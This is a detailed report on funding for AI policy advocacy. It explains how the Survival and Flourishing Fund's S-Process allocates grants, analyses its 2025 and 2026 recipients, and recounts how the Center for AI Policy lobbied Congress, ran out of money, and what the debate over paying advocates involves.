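Organisations use one form to apply to the round and to request a speculation grant, which is money paid before the evaluation is finished. Speculators, who are people trusted by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers, decide on these requests. Approval usually brings money within a month, while a full round takes six to eight months. It also guarantees that the evaluators can consider the application. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant, so a group that fails to convince a Speculator is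 rarely evaluated.

The evaluators, whom the fund calls Recommenders, then state how much they think each applicant should get. They do this with a marginal utility function, which gives the value of the next dollar to an applicant. That value falls as the applicant receives more. An evaluator might rate a think tank's first dollar at 10 and its 200,000th at zero, believing that the think tank would have hired everyone it needs by then.

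Next, the evaluators meet to compare their valuations. They choose discussion topics by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many topics as they like. They revise their valuations until the end of the last meeting and do not have to agree.

Tallinn fills in a similar set of functions for the evaluators. For each one, he states how much he values letting that person direct the next dollar, and how this value falls as the person directs more. Software combines the two sets of functions by simulating many ways of delegating the budget, and recommends a sum for each applicant. Tallinn can then adjust the sums. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), he may also make grants that the process did not endorse.

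A simplified example shows why the delegation matters. Suppose three evaluators have $60,000 to distribute between a think tank and a campaign group. Two value only the think tank. They rate its first dollar at 10, and the rating falls evenly to zero at $200,000. The third values only the campaign group and rates it on the same scale.

| Method | Think tank | Campaign group |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate $20,000 to each evaluator | $40,000 | $20,000 |
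| Average the three valuations | $60,000 | $0 |

If Tallinn trusts all three equally and delegates $20,000 to each, the two evaluators who support the think tank give it $40,000 in total, and the third gives the campaign group $20,000. If he averages their valuations instead, the think tank's first dollar scores 6.67, because two evaluators rate it at 10 and one at zero. The campaign group's first dollar scores 3.33. After the think tank has received the whole $60,000, its next dollar still scores 4.67, so the campaign group gets nothing. It would receive money only if the budget exceeded $100,000.

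Delegation produces less value than averaging if the average opinion is right. Each of the think tank's supporters values the $60,000 grant at 510,000 points, an average of 8.5 for each dollar, so averaging produces 1,020,000 points. Delegation produces 910,000, about 11% less, with 720,000 from the think tank and 190,000 from the campaign group. The argument for delegating anyway is that nobody knows which evaluator is right, and averaging would hide anything the lone supporter of campaigning had noticed and the others had missed.

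The fund intends this result, and says its system generally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone is excited about. An unpopular approach can therefore win funding with only one enthusiastic evaluator, if Tallinn trusts that person with enough money and does not change the result afterwards.

The danger is that the most optimistic evaluator may also be the most mistaken. Philosophers call a version of this problem the unilateralist's curse, in which any one member of a group can act alone, so the group acts whenever its most optimistic member wants to, even if the others have good reasons to hold back. The worry is more serious for campaigning than for most research. If Trevor Levin of Open Philanthropy is right that clumsy advocacy can put officials off the whole subject, a bad campaign grant wastes money and also harms other groups. Evaluators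 who object to a recommendation can publicly disendorse it, but this only adds an asterisk to the published list. In 2025 they disendorsed the recommendations for two companies, Ovelle Bio and Zig Zag Technology, and none of those for policy groups.

Tallinn also allocated some of his money through the software's Synthetic Mean Recommender, an imaginary evaluator whose valuations are the average of everyone's, weighted equally. It directed $3.58 million in 2025, about a tenth of the round. Its largest sums went to FAR AI, a technical research group ($676,000), the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI ($431,000), and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism ($402,000). It gave nothing to Encode, the Secure AI Project or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This is roughly the result expected from the example, although those groups may have scored lower because other evaluators had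 already given them money.

### Three tracks and twelve evaluators

The fund divides its evaluators into three tracks. The Main Track has six evaluators and a general brief. The Freedom Track and the Fairness Track, which the fund created in 2024, have three evaluators each. According to the fund's plans for 2026, the Freedom Track is meant to prevent AI from concentrating authority in governments, companies or elsewhere, and the Fairness Track is meant to support uses of AI that help people with little power. Applicants can flag an application for either track, but evaluators in every track may fund any eligible applicant.

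In practice the labels meant little in 2025. The fund acknowledged that evaluators had crossed track boundaries substantially.

| Source of recommendation | Evaluators | Expected | Recommended | Average per evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | $2.5 million |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | $4.7 million |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $1.8 million | $0.6 million |
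| Synthetic Mean | None | Not stated | $3.58 million | Not applicable |

The Freedom Track's three evaluators directed three and a half times as much money as the top of the range the fund had announced for them. On average, each directed nearly twice as much as a Main Track evaluator and almost eight times as much as a Fairness Track evaluator. Tallinn delegates the decisions but chooses how much weight to give each evaluator, and those choices therefore affected the results at least as much as the evaluators' opinions of the applicants.

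He also spent far more than the $10 million to $20 million the fund had estimated for the round. The 2024 round had also exceeded its estimate, by almost $5 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. A flexible budget helps unusual applicants, since a grant to a campaign group need not mean less money for a think tank.

Nine of the 12 evaluators agreed to let the fund publish their names. One was Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and served on the Freedom Track. Tallinn had given him an unconditional gift of $200,000 the year before. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz wrote that he spent more hours than the fund required but still could not investigate every promising application seriously, and that he relied heavily on heuristics. He had struggled to find enough worthy applicants in 2021, his first time as an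 evaluator, but by 2025 there were more good ones than the money could support.

Mowshowitz gave priority to organisations that influence the AI policies of governments or companies. He gave low priority to training and recruitment, partly because he expected other evaluators to favour them. An evaluator's numbers may therefore reflect a guess about what the others will do as well as an opinion of the applicant. They are also one person's judgement, made in less time than a Coefficient grantmaker spends on a single large grant.

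### Who received the policy money

The fund recommended money for almost 90 projects in this round, most of them on AI. The table covers 14 that mainly try to influence AI policy or public opinion about AI, divided into three groups. The first contains advocacy organisations, which mainly try to persuade decision-makers to adopt particular AI policies. The second contains organisations that mainly inform the public or officials about the dangers of AI. The third contains the six think tanks and policy institutes that received the most money.

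| Recipient | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Synthetic Mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Advocacy groups** | | | | | |
| AI Policy Institute | $958,000 | $584,000 | $0 | $93,000 | $1,635,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $445,000 | $228,000 | $0 | $98,000 | $772,000 |
| Encode | $12,000 | $504,000 | $0 | $0 | $516,000 |
| Secure AI Project | $33,000 | $331,000 | $19,000 | $0 | $383,000 |
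| **Public information about AI risk** | | | | | |
| AI Futures Project | $1,530,000 | $361,000 | $0 | $144,000 | $2,035,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| Palisade Research | $477,000 | $441,000 | $0 | $216,000 | $1,133,000 |
| CivAI | $114,000 | $391,000 | $5,000 | $91,000 | $600,000 |
| **Think tanks and policy institutes** | | | | | |
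| RAND | $274,000 | $749,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,022,000 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $402,000 | $355,000 | $0 | $21,000 | $777,000 |
| GovAI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | $351,000 | $230,000 | $43,000 | $96,000 | $719,000 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $34,000 | $538,000 | $0 | $0 | $572,000 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $527,000 | $38,000 | $0 | $0 | $565,000 |

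The four advocacy groups together received $3.31 million, just under 10% of the round. The six think tanks received $4.41 million, or 13%, not counting several smaller policy institutes.

The advocacy share depends on which groups are counted. The Center for Humane Technology, which received $468,000, campaigns about social media as well as AI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) now argues publicly for a halt to AI development. Including both raises the share to about 16%. With or without them, the share is far higher than in the AI safety field as a whole, where the rough estimate for direct advocacy was under 3%.

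Very little of this money paid for public campaigning. The AI Policy Institute commissions opinion polls on AI and presents the results to journalists and politicians, but it doesn't organise the public. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is a conventional lobbying group, and the Secure AI Project works with state legislators on bills that would require AI companies to publish and follow safety plans. Only Encode, which grew out of a student movement, had much of a grassroots side. Tallinn's evaluators were more willing than Coefficient to fund lobbying, but in 2025 they too preferred people with access to legislators.

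Of the four groups, the AI Policy Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had enough support from Main Track evaluators to receive substantial grants even without the Freedom Track. Encode and the Secure AI Project depended on the Freedom Track, which supplied 98% and 86% of their recommended funding, respectively.

The Secure AI Project received more than the table shows, because speculators had already awarded it $520,000 and the fund's rules let a group keep its speculation grant if the evaluators recommend less. With that adjustment, the four groups received $3.44 million of the $34.92 million the fund expected to distribute, still just under 10%.

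### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

MIRI is the round's best example of an unusual position with a few strong supporters. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000, under another name, and for most of its history it did mathematical research on how to make a highly capable AI safe. Its leaders concluded that this research would not succeed in time. In 2024 they made public communication and policy their priority, and they now want an international agreement to stop the development of AI systems far more capable than people. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

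MIRI's demand is about as radical as the protest groups', but MIRI makes its case through books, articles, interviews and briefings. Unlike those groups, it also has a long record of technical work, which gives it standing with AI safety researchers.

The round recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI. The Freedom Track recommended $1,561,000 of that (97%), its largest recommendation for anyone. Main Track evaluators recommended the remaining $46,000, and the Fairness Track and the Synthetic Mean recommended nothing.

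An obvious conflict of interest may explain at least part of the gap more simply than a rejection of MIRI's views by the Main Track. Soares and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, were two of the track's six evaluators. If they stayed out of the decision, the two people in the track most likely to support MIRI could not do so. The other four apparently saw little reason to make up the difference, perhaps because they knew that the Freedom Track would fund MIRI.

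The published figures also don't show whether MIRI had one strong supporter or three, because the fund reports totals by track, not by individual. The Freedom Track's membership had barely changed since 2024. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), Mowshowitz and Nell Watson both served on it that year, when MIRI received only $54,000. Much of the increase must therefore be due to something other than membership, such as MIRI's new strategy, the size of its request or Tallinn's willingness to let the Freedom Track spend more.

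Tallinn promised most of the grant as a matching pledge, which he pays only if the recipient raises money from other donors.

### Matching pledges

The fund introduced matching pledges in 2025 to bring in other donors and make recipients less dependent on Tallinn. Applicants who want a pledge choose a deadline and a rate, between 25 cents and $4 from Tallinn for every dollar they raise elsewhere. Applicants who accept a pledge instead of an ordinary grant get a higher evaluation, because the software counts the good that the outside money would do.

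MIRI chose a one-for-one match, so to collect the full pledge it had to raise the same amount from other donors by 31 December 2025. The announcement listed the pledge as $1,392,000, the amount left after a $215,000 speculation grant, but the fund's later grant list marks the whole $1,607,000 as matching money.

GovAI agreed to harder terms. The $696,000 pledged to it pays out at 25 cents for each outside dollar, so it had to raise $2.78 million by the end of September 2026 to receive the full amount. This may be easy for an institution that Coefficient already supports, but a young campaign group without other wealthy donors would find it much harder. The higher evaluation that comes with a pledge therefore probably helps established organisations most.

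About $9.7 million of the 2025 recommendations, or 28%, depended on matching. None of the money for the four advocacy groups did, and they received about 13% of the round's unconditional funding.

### Who was next in line

PauseAI and ControlAI are not on the 2025 list of recipients. The fund does not publish the names of unsuccessful applicants, so they may not have applied, no Speculator may have approved them, or the evaluators may not have been interested. PauseAI US had evidently applied for the 2024 round. By April 2025 it had posted a fundraising appeal on Manifund, a website where donors pick charitable projects to support, under the line "SFF main round did us dirty!"

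The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives some idea of how close other groups came. To help other donors find good projects, the fund reran its simulation with $5 million more to spend, and again with $15 million more. It published the extra sum for each group that would have received at least $100,000 more, or at least 10% of its request.

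| Recipient | Extra with $5 million more | Extra with $15 million more |
|---|---|---|
| METR | $220,000 | $1,210,000 |
| SecureBio | $780,000 | $950,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $90,000 | $840,000 |
| Palisade Research | $40,000 | $460,000 |
| Center for Humane Technology | $110,000 | $440,000 |
| RAND | $110,000 | $360,000 |
| GovAI | $110,000 | $290,000 |
| Secure AI Project | $110,000 | $220,000 |
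| Encode | $50,000 | $170,000 |
| MIRI | $30,000 | $160,000 |

With the larger budget, METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, would have gained the most. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund would have gained the third most, and its grant would have more than doubled, so the evaluators were willing to fund more lobbying than they did. MIRI's supporters, by contrast, seem to have given it nearly as much as they wanted to.

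Neither PauseAI nor ControlAI appears in either simulation. The fund's cut-off may have hidden a small sum, and the published list usually names the charity that receives the money, which can be a sponsor with several projects. Still, even a budget more than 40% larger would apparently have given both groups little or nothing. Their problem in 2025 was a lack of enthusiastic evaluators, which a larger budget could not fix.

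### The 2026 round

For 2026, the fund had planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million, including $2 million to $4 million for each of three new themes: climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The 2026 entries on its grant list add up to about $63.1 million, of which Tallinn supplies $34.1 million and a new donor, Dustin Moskovitz, supplies the other $29 million.

PauseAI Global, the international organisation of the PauseAI movement, received $1,497,000, of which Tallinn gave $1,017,000 and Moskovitz gave $480,000. It was the tenth-largest grant in the round, and none of it depended on matching. The movement's German branch received another $38,000 from Tallinn. These are the first grants to PauseAI on the list, which goes back to 2019. Neither ControlAI nor PauseAI US has ever appeared on it.

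With the grant to PauseAI Global, Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, has now given more than $1 million to a movement that wants to stop such companies from building more powerful models. Moskovitz's $480,000 is more surprising, because Coefficient, which gives away most of his money, has no recorded grant to any AI protest group. A different set of people advised him on this grant.

It is unclear how much Moskovitz personally wanted to fund PauseAI. In the S-Process, a donor states how much he trusts each evaluator, and the grants follow from that unless he changes them at the end. He may have approved of the grant or merely declined to block it. The grant list does not break down the 2026 sums by evaluator or track, so it does not show how many evaluators supported PauseAI.

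Two donors who use the same evaluators can still divide their money very differently, because each decides how much to trust each evaluator. Good Ancestors Policy, the Australian advocacy group that Open Philanthropy had also funded, received $521,000 from Moskovitz and $11,000 from Tallinn. METR could receive up to $2.2 million from Tallinn and nothing from Moskovitz. GovAI and the AI Futures Project also received money only from Tallinn. Moskovitz may have seen no need to give to GovAI twice, since he already supports it through Coefficient.

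Moskovitz's largest policy grants went to the inside track. He gave $1,723,000 to the Effective Institutions Project, which advises on how powerful institutions make decisions, and $1,246,000 to the Oxford China Policy Lab. He also gave $785,000 to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology think tank with good connections among Republicans. According to Benjamin Todd, Open Philanthropy had stopped funding organisations of this kind by early 2025. Tallinn has supported the foundation since at least 2023, and in 2026 he gave $295,000 to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group.

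Total funding for advocacy did not increase with the addition of PauseAI. The 2026 grants include none of the four advocacy groups from 2025 and no general support for MIRI. The 2024 figures in the table below include grants from the fund's Initiative Committee, which chooses recipients without asking for applications.

| Recipient | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | $442,000 | $1,635,000 | None listed |
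| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $2,621,000 | $772,000 | None listed |
| Encode | $50,000 | $516,000 | None listed |
| Secure AI Project | None listed | $383,000 | None listed |
| MIRI | $54,000 | $1,607,000 | None listed |
| PauseAI Global and PauseAI Deutschland | None listed | None listed | $1,535,000 |
| ControlAI | None listed | None listed | None listed |

Advocacy groups' share of S-Process funding has fallen. In 2024 they received about 14% of the main round, including $424,000 for Global Shield, $288,000 for the Center for AI Policy and smaller sums for Good Ancestors and the Midas Project, which campaigns for AI companies to keep their safety promises. Their share was just under 10% in 2025. In 2026, PauseAI and Good Ancestors together received about 3% of a round more than three times the size of the 2024 round.

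The fall may not mean that Tallinn or his evaluators turned against lobbying. The grant list may omit late recommendations, and Tallinn can give outside the process, as he did in 2024 with $1 million for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The lobbying groups may also have had less need to apply in 2026, when new donors with much larger sums began spending on lobbying and elections.

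## The Center for AI Policy: a lobbying group that ran out of funding

In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $288,000 to the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group in Washington. A year later the Center had run out of money and closed. Its executive director, the lawyer Jason Green-Lowe, and a former member of its policy staff have published unusually detailed accounts of what the group did and why donors lost interest. Both argue that AI safety donors badly underfund advocacy, though both had a personal stake. The funders have said much less in public, and the best evidence of their reasons is the rejection letters that Green-Lowe published.

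### Asking Congress for an AI safety law

Four volunteers with no political experience started the Center in June 2023. As a 501(c)(4), it could lobby without limit. Its staff told congressional offices directly that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, improve itself faster than anyone could control, or gradually take power away from humans. Such openness was rare. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), the head of the French think tank CeSIA wrote that, among think tanks whose members discuss these dangers freely in private, almost all obscure them in public.

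Green-Lowe concentrated on Congress because its decisions last. A president can cancel a predecessor's order, as Trump did with Biden's, and federal law can override state law, but Congress rarely repeals its own laws.

In April 2024 the Center published the Responsible AI Act, a model bill that would require licences for the most advanced AI. Independent auditors would examine each new model, and a small federal office could block its release if the audit was inadequate. Operators of the largest data centres would have to know who their customers were, and wholesalers would report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter. Groups that suffered at least $1 billion in damage from an AI disaster could sue, and the government would gain emergency powers to stop an AI system that was escaping human control. A revised version in April 2025 gave private auditors a larger role and the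 federal bureaucracy a smaller one, to appeal to Republicans.

The Center did not ask for a halt to AI development. Green-Lowe reported that congressional staffers gave his team blank stares and soon ended the meeting when it raised a halt, but invited it back when it talked about mandatory audits. He guessed that Congress would consider a unilateral halt only after months of protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War. The bill would still have helped a future government impose a halt, because officials would already know who owned the chips and have experts to advise them.

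### What 406 meetings produced

The Center counted 406 meetings with congressional staff in its two years, and its eight briefings reached more than 150 staffers. It had two lobbyists for 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. Green-Lowe said they met most of the staffers responsible for AI policy about once a quarter. But 406 meetings in two years is about 51 a quarter, enough to see only about 50 people that often. Focusing on so few may have been sensible, since few members of Congress work seriously on AI, but it fell far short of covering all of Congress.

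The Center's clearest claim to influence is that three congressional offices accepted its edits to their draft bills. One edit expanded a safety office's powers, and others protected safety officials' financial independence or gave new powers to an agency able to use them. None of the bills passed. The Center refused to name the offices because doing so would break a Washington convention, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

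It publicly endorsed about a dozen other bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It was the only organisation listed as an endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for companies that sell synthetic DNA. This suggests the Center did some useful work that larger groups had neglected. Its claim to have made press coverage of AI safety more sympathetic is weaker, because many other people were talking to the same journalists.

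The former staff member's most straightforward answer to whether the work had any impact was "we don't really know." The Center was preparing for a moment when Congress would want to act, probably after an AI disaster or a surge of public concern. Green-Lowe thought the movement had wasted such a moment in spring 2023, when warnings about AI alarmed Congress but AI safety groups had no bill ready and no lobbyists to promote one. A group with this strategy could do its job well for years without getting a law passed, and its record would look much the same to donors as that of a group doing its job badly.

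Green-Lowe put the cost to donors at about $2 million. That paid for the 406 meetings, the model bill, the briefings, 14 research papers and a weekly newsletter, so each meeting cost less than about $4,900. Nobody has published a comparable figure for other lobbying groups.

### From easy money to none

In 2024 several donors gave the Center six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that hiring someone took him 80 hours, while raising the money for a year of that person's salary took one hour. He hired as fast as he could, and the staff reached ten in January 2025.

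Then the Center's funding fell by more than half. It needed at least $133,000 a month, or $1.6 million a year, and by May 2025 it had about $150,000 left. Green-Lowe appealed to the public, warning that the Center would close within 30 days. The Future of Life Institute was not due to announce its grants until June. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would probably not pay until September or October, and it had said it would limit its grants to 501(c)(4) groups. Another donor had promised money to a new charitable arm that the IRS had not yet approved. The Center stopped work around June, although Green-Lowe kept its corporation and website in place in case funding appeared.

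Some readers asked Green-Lowe why he had not appealed to the public sooner. He conceded that perhaps he should have, but said he had not expected to raise much that way and had tried only when institutional funding unexpectedly ran out.

The institutions' refusals also discouraged small donors. One reader argued that when every major donor has declined to fund a group, other donors should suspect that the major ones know something damaging. Green-Lowe replied that he would probably have accepted the funders' judgment if one of them had told him whom the Center had offended or why its proposals were unrealistic. The reader's caution was reasonable for someone who could not investigate the Center, but if many donors reason this way, a few funders' doubts can lead donors in general to refuse.

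### What the funders told the Center

Open Philanthropy gave the fullest explanation. It respected the Center's thinking on policy and rated its lobbying record higher than it had at first, but it doubted the staff's political skills and said the Center did not meet its "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups. It said it set that bar because such grants are sensitive and receive less favourable tax treatment. It added that several other advocacy groups were doing great work and that there were not enough donors for all of them.

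Green-Lowe had written in his appeal that no funder had shared specific criticisms. Doubts about political skill are a criticism, but a vague one, and he complained that Open Philanthropy never explained how it had measured that skill.

Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, told the Center it was doing good work but that AI policy had more promising opportunities than Longview's donors could fund. Macroscopic Ventures, another AI safety funder, declined without giving a reason. The Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist fund that mostly supports research and training, sent a standard rejection in March 2024. One of its managers later told Green-Lowe he worried that the Center failed to distinguish the danger of unreliable AI from the danger of AI killing everyone, and that it might give up honesty to gain influence. Another manager, who had worked at the Center until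 February 2024, thought political advocacy was unpromising in general.

The Center's legal form also prevented it from getting some funding. The table shows what the former staff member found in funders' public grant lists in 2025 and how each funder responded to the Center.

| Funder | Grants to 501(c)(4) groups | Response to the Center |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Several | Funded it in 2024 |
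| Open Philanthropy | One listed, to Americans for Responsible Innovation | Declined |
| Longview Philanthropy | None listed, but it does not publish most of its grants | Declined |
| Long-Term Future Fund | None found | Declined |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | None found | No application on record |
| Founders Pledge | Excluded from its AI recommendations and its catastrophic risk fund | No application on record |

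Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, is the only one of the six with a clear exclusion. The Long-Term Future Fund and its spin-off, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, appear never to have made such a grant. Manifund, a donation website, was willing to pass on donations but had a limited budget for 501(c)(4) groups because it is itself a charity. It could promise to pass on $50,000 if donors gave that much, but was unsure about the $400,000 the Center hoped for.

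Coefficient Giving has also argued that a single large funder cannot easily support policy work because an advocate's funding sources affect how officials see them. A right-of-centre group therefore benefits from recognisably right-of-centre donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones. This is a good reason for a policy group to have several donors, but it does not help a group whose other donors have left.

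### Three explanations for the closure

The former staff member first blamed the funders' general aversion to advocacy, but gave the Center's own mistakes more weight after talking to people who knew the funding world. The most serious mistake was hiring too quickly. Some employees were poorly suited to their jobs, and the group lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two members of the founding team left early.

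One of them was Thomas Larsen, who left in spring 2024, less than a year after helping to start the Center. According to Green-Lowe, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and doubted that the Center could succeed before the arrival of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He also preferred research and writing to the work the Center needed. Green-Lowe thinks Larsen's departure is the main reason the funding stopped, and that funders gave it far too much weight. No funder has confirmed this, but it fits the timing, and donors who had given large sums after one short call were probably trusting the people more than the plan.

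The funders' high standard for advocacy is the best-documented explanation, because Open Philanthropy put it in writing. The former staff member said that few funders entirely opposed advocacy but that many demanded a quality very few groups could reach. Some of the people consulted would have welcomed a successor to the Center, so they do not seem to have thought the idea was bad.

A preference for research explains less about this rejection. Open Philanthropy and Longview both compared the Center with other policy or advocacy groups, and neither said it had lost to a research project. But the preference may have determined how much money was available for advocacy groups as a whole. With a larger budget, Open Philanthropy might have funded an imperfect lobbying group as well as the better ones. The Center's weaknesses may explain why it closed rather than another group, but weaknesses like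 these were enough to close a group because the budget was small.

### The case against paying for advocates

The objections mostly concern the harm a bad advocate can do to others. The most immediate is that a weak lobbying group takes up time officials would have given to a better one. The former staff member replied that AI safety groups compete for time mainly with other causes and with their opponents, and that one good meeting makes an office more willing to accept the next. Representative Bill Foster attended other AI safety events after coming to the Center's demonstration of AI dangers in February 2025, but he is only one congressman and may already have been interested.

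Green-Lowe's own estimate that the average congressional staffer has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI makes this worry more serious. If so, one half-hour meeting with the Center could use up all of that time. But he also described senior staff who met with the Center repeatedly and asked for its advice, so attention does grow in offices that become interested.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* also answers the worry about crowding. It mainly argues that people seldom change their minds until they hear a message from several independent sources, so funders are wrong to treat a second group repeating it as redundant. The essay cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the most effective known methods of persuasion, moved attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. If one conversation changes so little, a single meeting with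 a bad advocate probably does less harm than funders fear, and a meeting with a good advocate also helps less. The evidence concerns voters, though, and a badly briefed staffer may also refuse to meet the next group.

Another worry is that advocates will make AI safety a partisan issue, which the Center tried to avoid by working with offices of both parties. By mid-2026, 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats in Congress had publicly discussed the loss of human control over AI or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). These figures come from an essay in which the head of CeSIA argues that the issue has already become partisan, but they suggest that three years of advocacy had not tied it to one party. A careless campaign could still make it partisan.

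Advocates may also succeed in passing a bad law. Congress has fully repealed less than one law per two-year term on average, according to the former staff member, and the Center had chosen to lobby Congress because its laws last. A mistaken definition of "dangerous AI" could therefore stay in force for decades. Green-Lowe pointed out that the Center's model bill allowed its administrator to update every technical threshold as AI changed. The former staff member suggested that Congress could also add an expiry date. These provisions would help more with outdated thresholds than with a bad institution, since an agency captured by the industry would itself control the updates.

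The policy analyst Dean Ball, who takes superintelligence fairly seriously, fears that early action will fix the wrong approach in law and give power to an incompetent and self-interested government. *The current bottleneck* traces the disagreement over early action to the odds of disaster. If AI has about an even chance of taking control from humans, a flawed law looks much less dangerous than no law, but if the chance is very small, waiting adds little risk. People who disagree about the odds will disagree about advocacy even if they agree on everything else, and nobody has a reliable way to measure the odds. The case for passing a flawed law also depends on that law reducing the danger at least a little.

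The researcher Richard Ngo makes a different objection, that warnings about AI can speed up its development. People who hear that a technology is extremely powerful may decide to build it first, and the essay names OpenAI as a lab that began this way. The essay replies that warnings backfire mainly when they come without a concrete proposal, and that advocates now have plenty of proposals, as the Center, at least, did with its full bill.

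### The case for paying for advocates

Green-Lowe set out the opposing case in a seven-post series, *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025). He argued that good policy ideas do not spread by themselves. He called at least 11 measures "orphaned" because researchers had proposed them but nobody had drafted them as detailed legislation or presented them to decision-makers. In his view, another paper would not help any of them much, and someone needed to write the bill and keep visiting congressional offices with it.

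His best evidence is how little some congressional offices knew about AI. In December 2024 he met staff from at least five offices, some of them on the Judiciary Committee, who were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. In February 2025 a member of Congress did not know that people cannot directly read how a large language model reaches its answers. In April a district office director asked for material explaining what a data centre is. These are one lobbyist's anecdotes, but researchers had published these basic facts long before, so publication alone had evidently not been enough to inform these offices.

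Open Philanthropy has cited a successful case to explain its support for research. Before the Soviet Union broke up, Ash Carter and colleagues wrote a report on the danger to its nuclear arsenal. The president of the Carnegie foundation arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Nunn later said that it had an "astounding effect" on him. Carter helped draft the law that followed, which provided hundreds of millions of dollars to help former Soviet states decommission their weapons. The case supports both research and advocacy, because the senators needed the report but acted after Carter and his colleagues had explained it in person, at a meeting that a well-connected funder had arranged. It suggests that researchers can be effective advocates when somebody gives them access, and does not show that a separate lobbying group is necessary.

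Green-Lowe doubts that many researchers do advocacy well, because someone who spends a tenth of the week on it gets less practice than a full-time lobbyist and knows fewer staffers. He ranks work by its distance from the government decisions that change what AI companies do. Lobbying is one step away, drafting a bill is two, commenting on someone else's proposal is three and general theory is four. Each step can fail, so work several steps away helps only if many people nearer the decision can use it.

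Green-Lowe also gives a formula in which the value of AI governance work is the quality of the ideas multiplied by the power of the advocacy behind them. He counted about 258 researchers and advocates combined in the United States. The table shows what different divisions of them would produce if quality rose in proportion to the number of researchers and power in proportion to the number of advocates.

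| Division of staff | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers × advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's 2025 count | 202.5 | 55.75 | 11,289 |
| Equal numbers | 129.1 | 129.1 | 16,673 |
| Three advocates for each researcher | 64.6 | 193.7 | 12,505 |

An equal division does 48% better than the existing one, but having three advocates for each researcher does only 11% better than the existing one. *The current bottleneck* recommends one advocate for each researcher, and perhaps as many as three. Having more advocates than researchers makes sense only if more research would add little to what people already know, as Green-Lowe believes. The main objection to his case also follows from the formula: if the idea is harmful, its quality is negative, and every additional advocate makes the result worse.

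Supporters of advocacy add that AI is becoming political whether or not safety groups take part, and events have confirmed this more clearly than any of their other premises. The technology industry now has its own large political operation, and it already had far more access to officials. *The current bottleneck* cites a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, of 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023. Industry had 84 of them, civil society groups had 12 and academics had one. If safety groups stay away, officials will hear mostly from companies. This is a good reason to have some advocates, but it leaves open whether a particular group is good enough to be one of them.

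The Center's theory is that a crisis produces good laws only if officials already understand the problem and have a proposal to hand. On that view, donors shouldn't wait for an accident to make the danger obvious, even if events persuade officials better than lobbyists do. The head of CeSIA concedes that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities alarmed governments in 2026, may have done more for political awareness of cyber risks than every civil society group combined. Yet in meetings with ministers' advisers, the concern stopped at hacking, and some officials still suspected marketing. This is one participant's impression, but it fits the Center's theory.

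### How much money advocacy receives

Green-Lowe calculated his ratio of 3.6 researchers to one advocate from organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles. He classified people by job title and divided managers and support staff between the two groups. He left out government employees, most professors, people who work on technical safety and people who mainly recruit or train others. Several of these choices change the ratio. He did not publish the list because some organisations prefer not to be known for AI safety, but he offered to share it privately with people who had questions.

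| Change to the count | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Add all ten of the Center's staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Add Epoch AI's 22 staff as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| Add 64 researchers at three British institutes | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
| Credit researchers with some part-time advocacy | 180 | 65 | 2.8 |

Researchers outnumber advocates by at least about three to one in every version, so the imbalance is real even though the exact ratio is uncertain. The former staff member thought five to one was more realistic.

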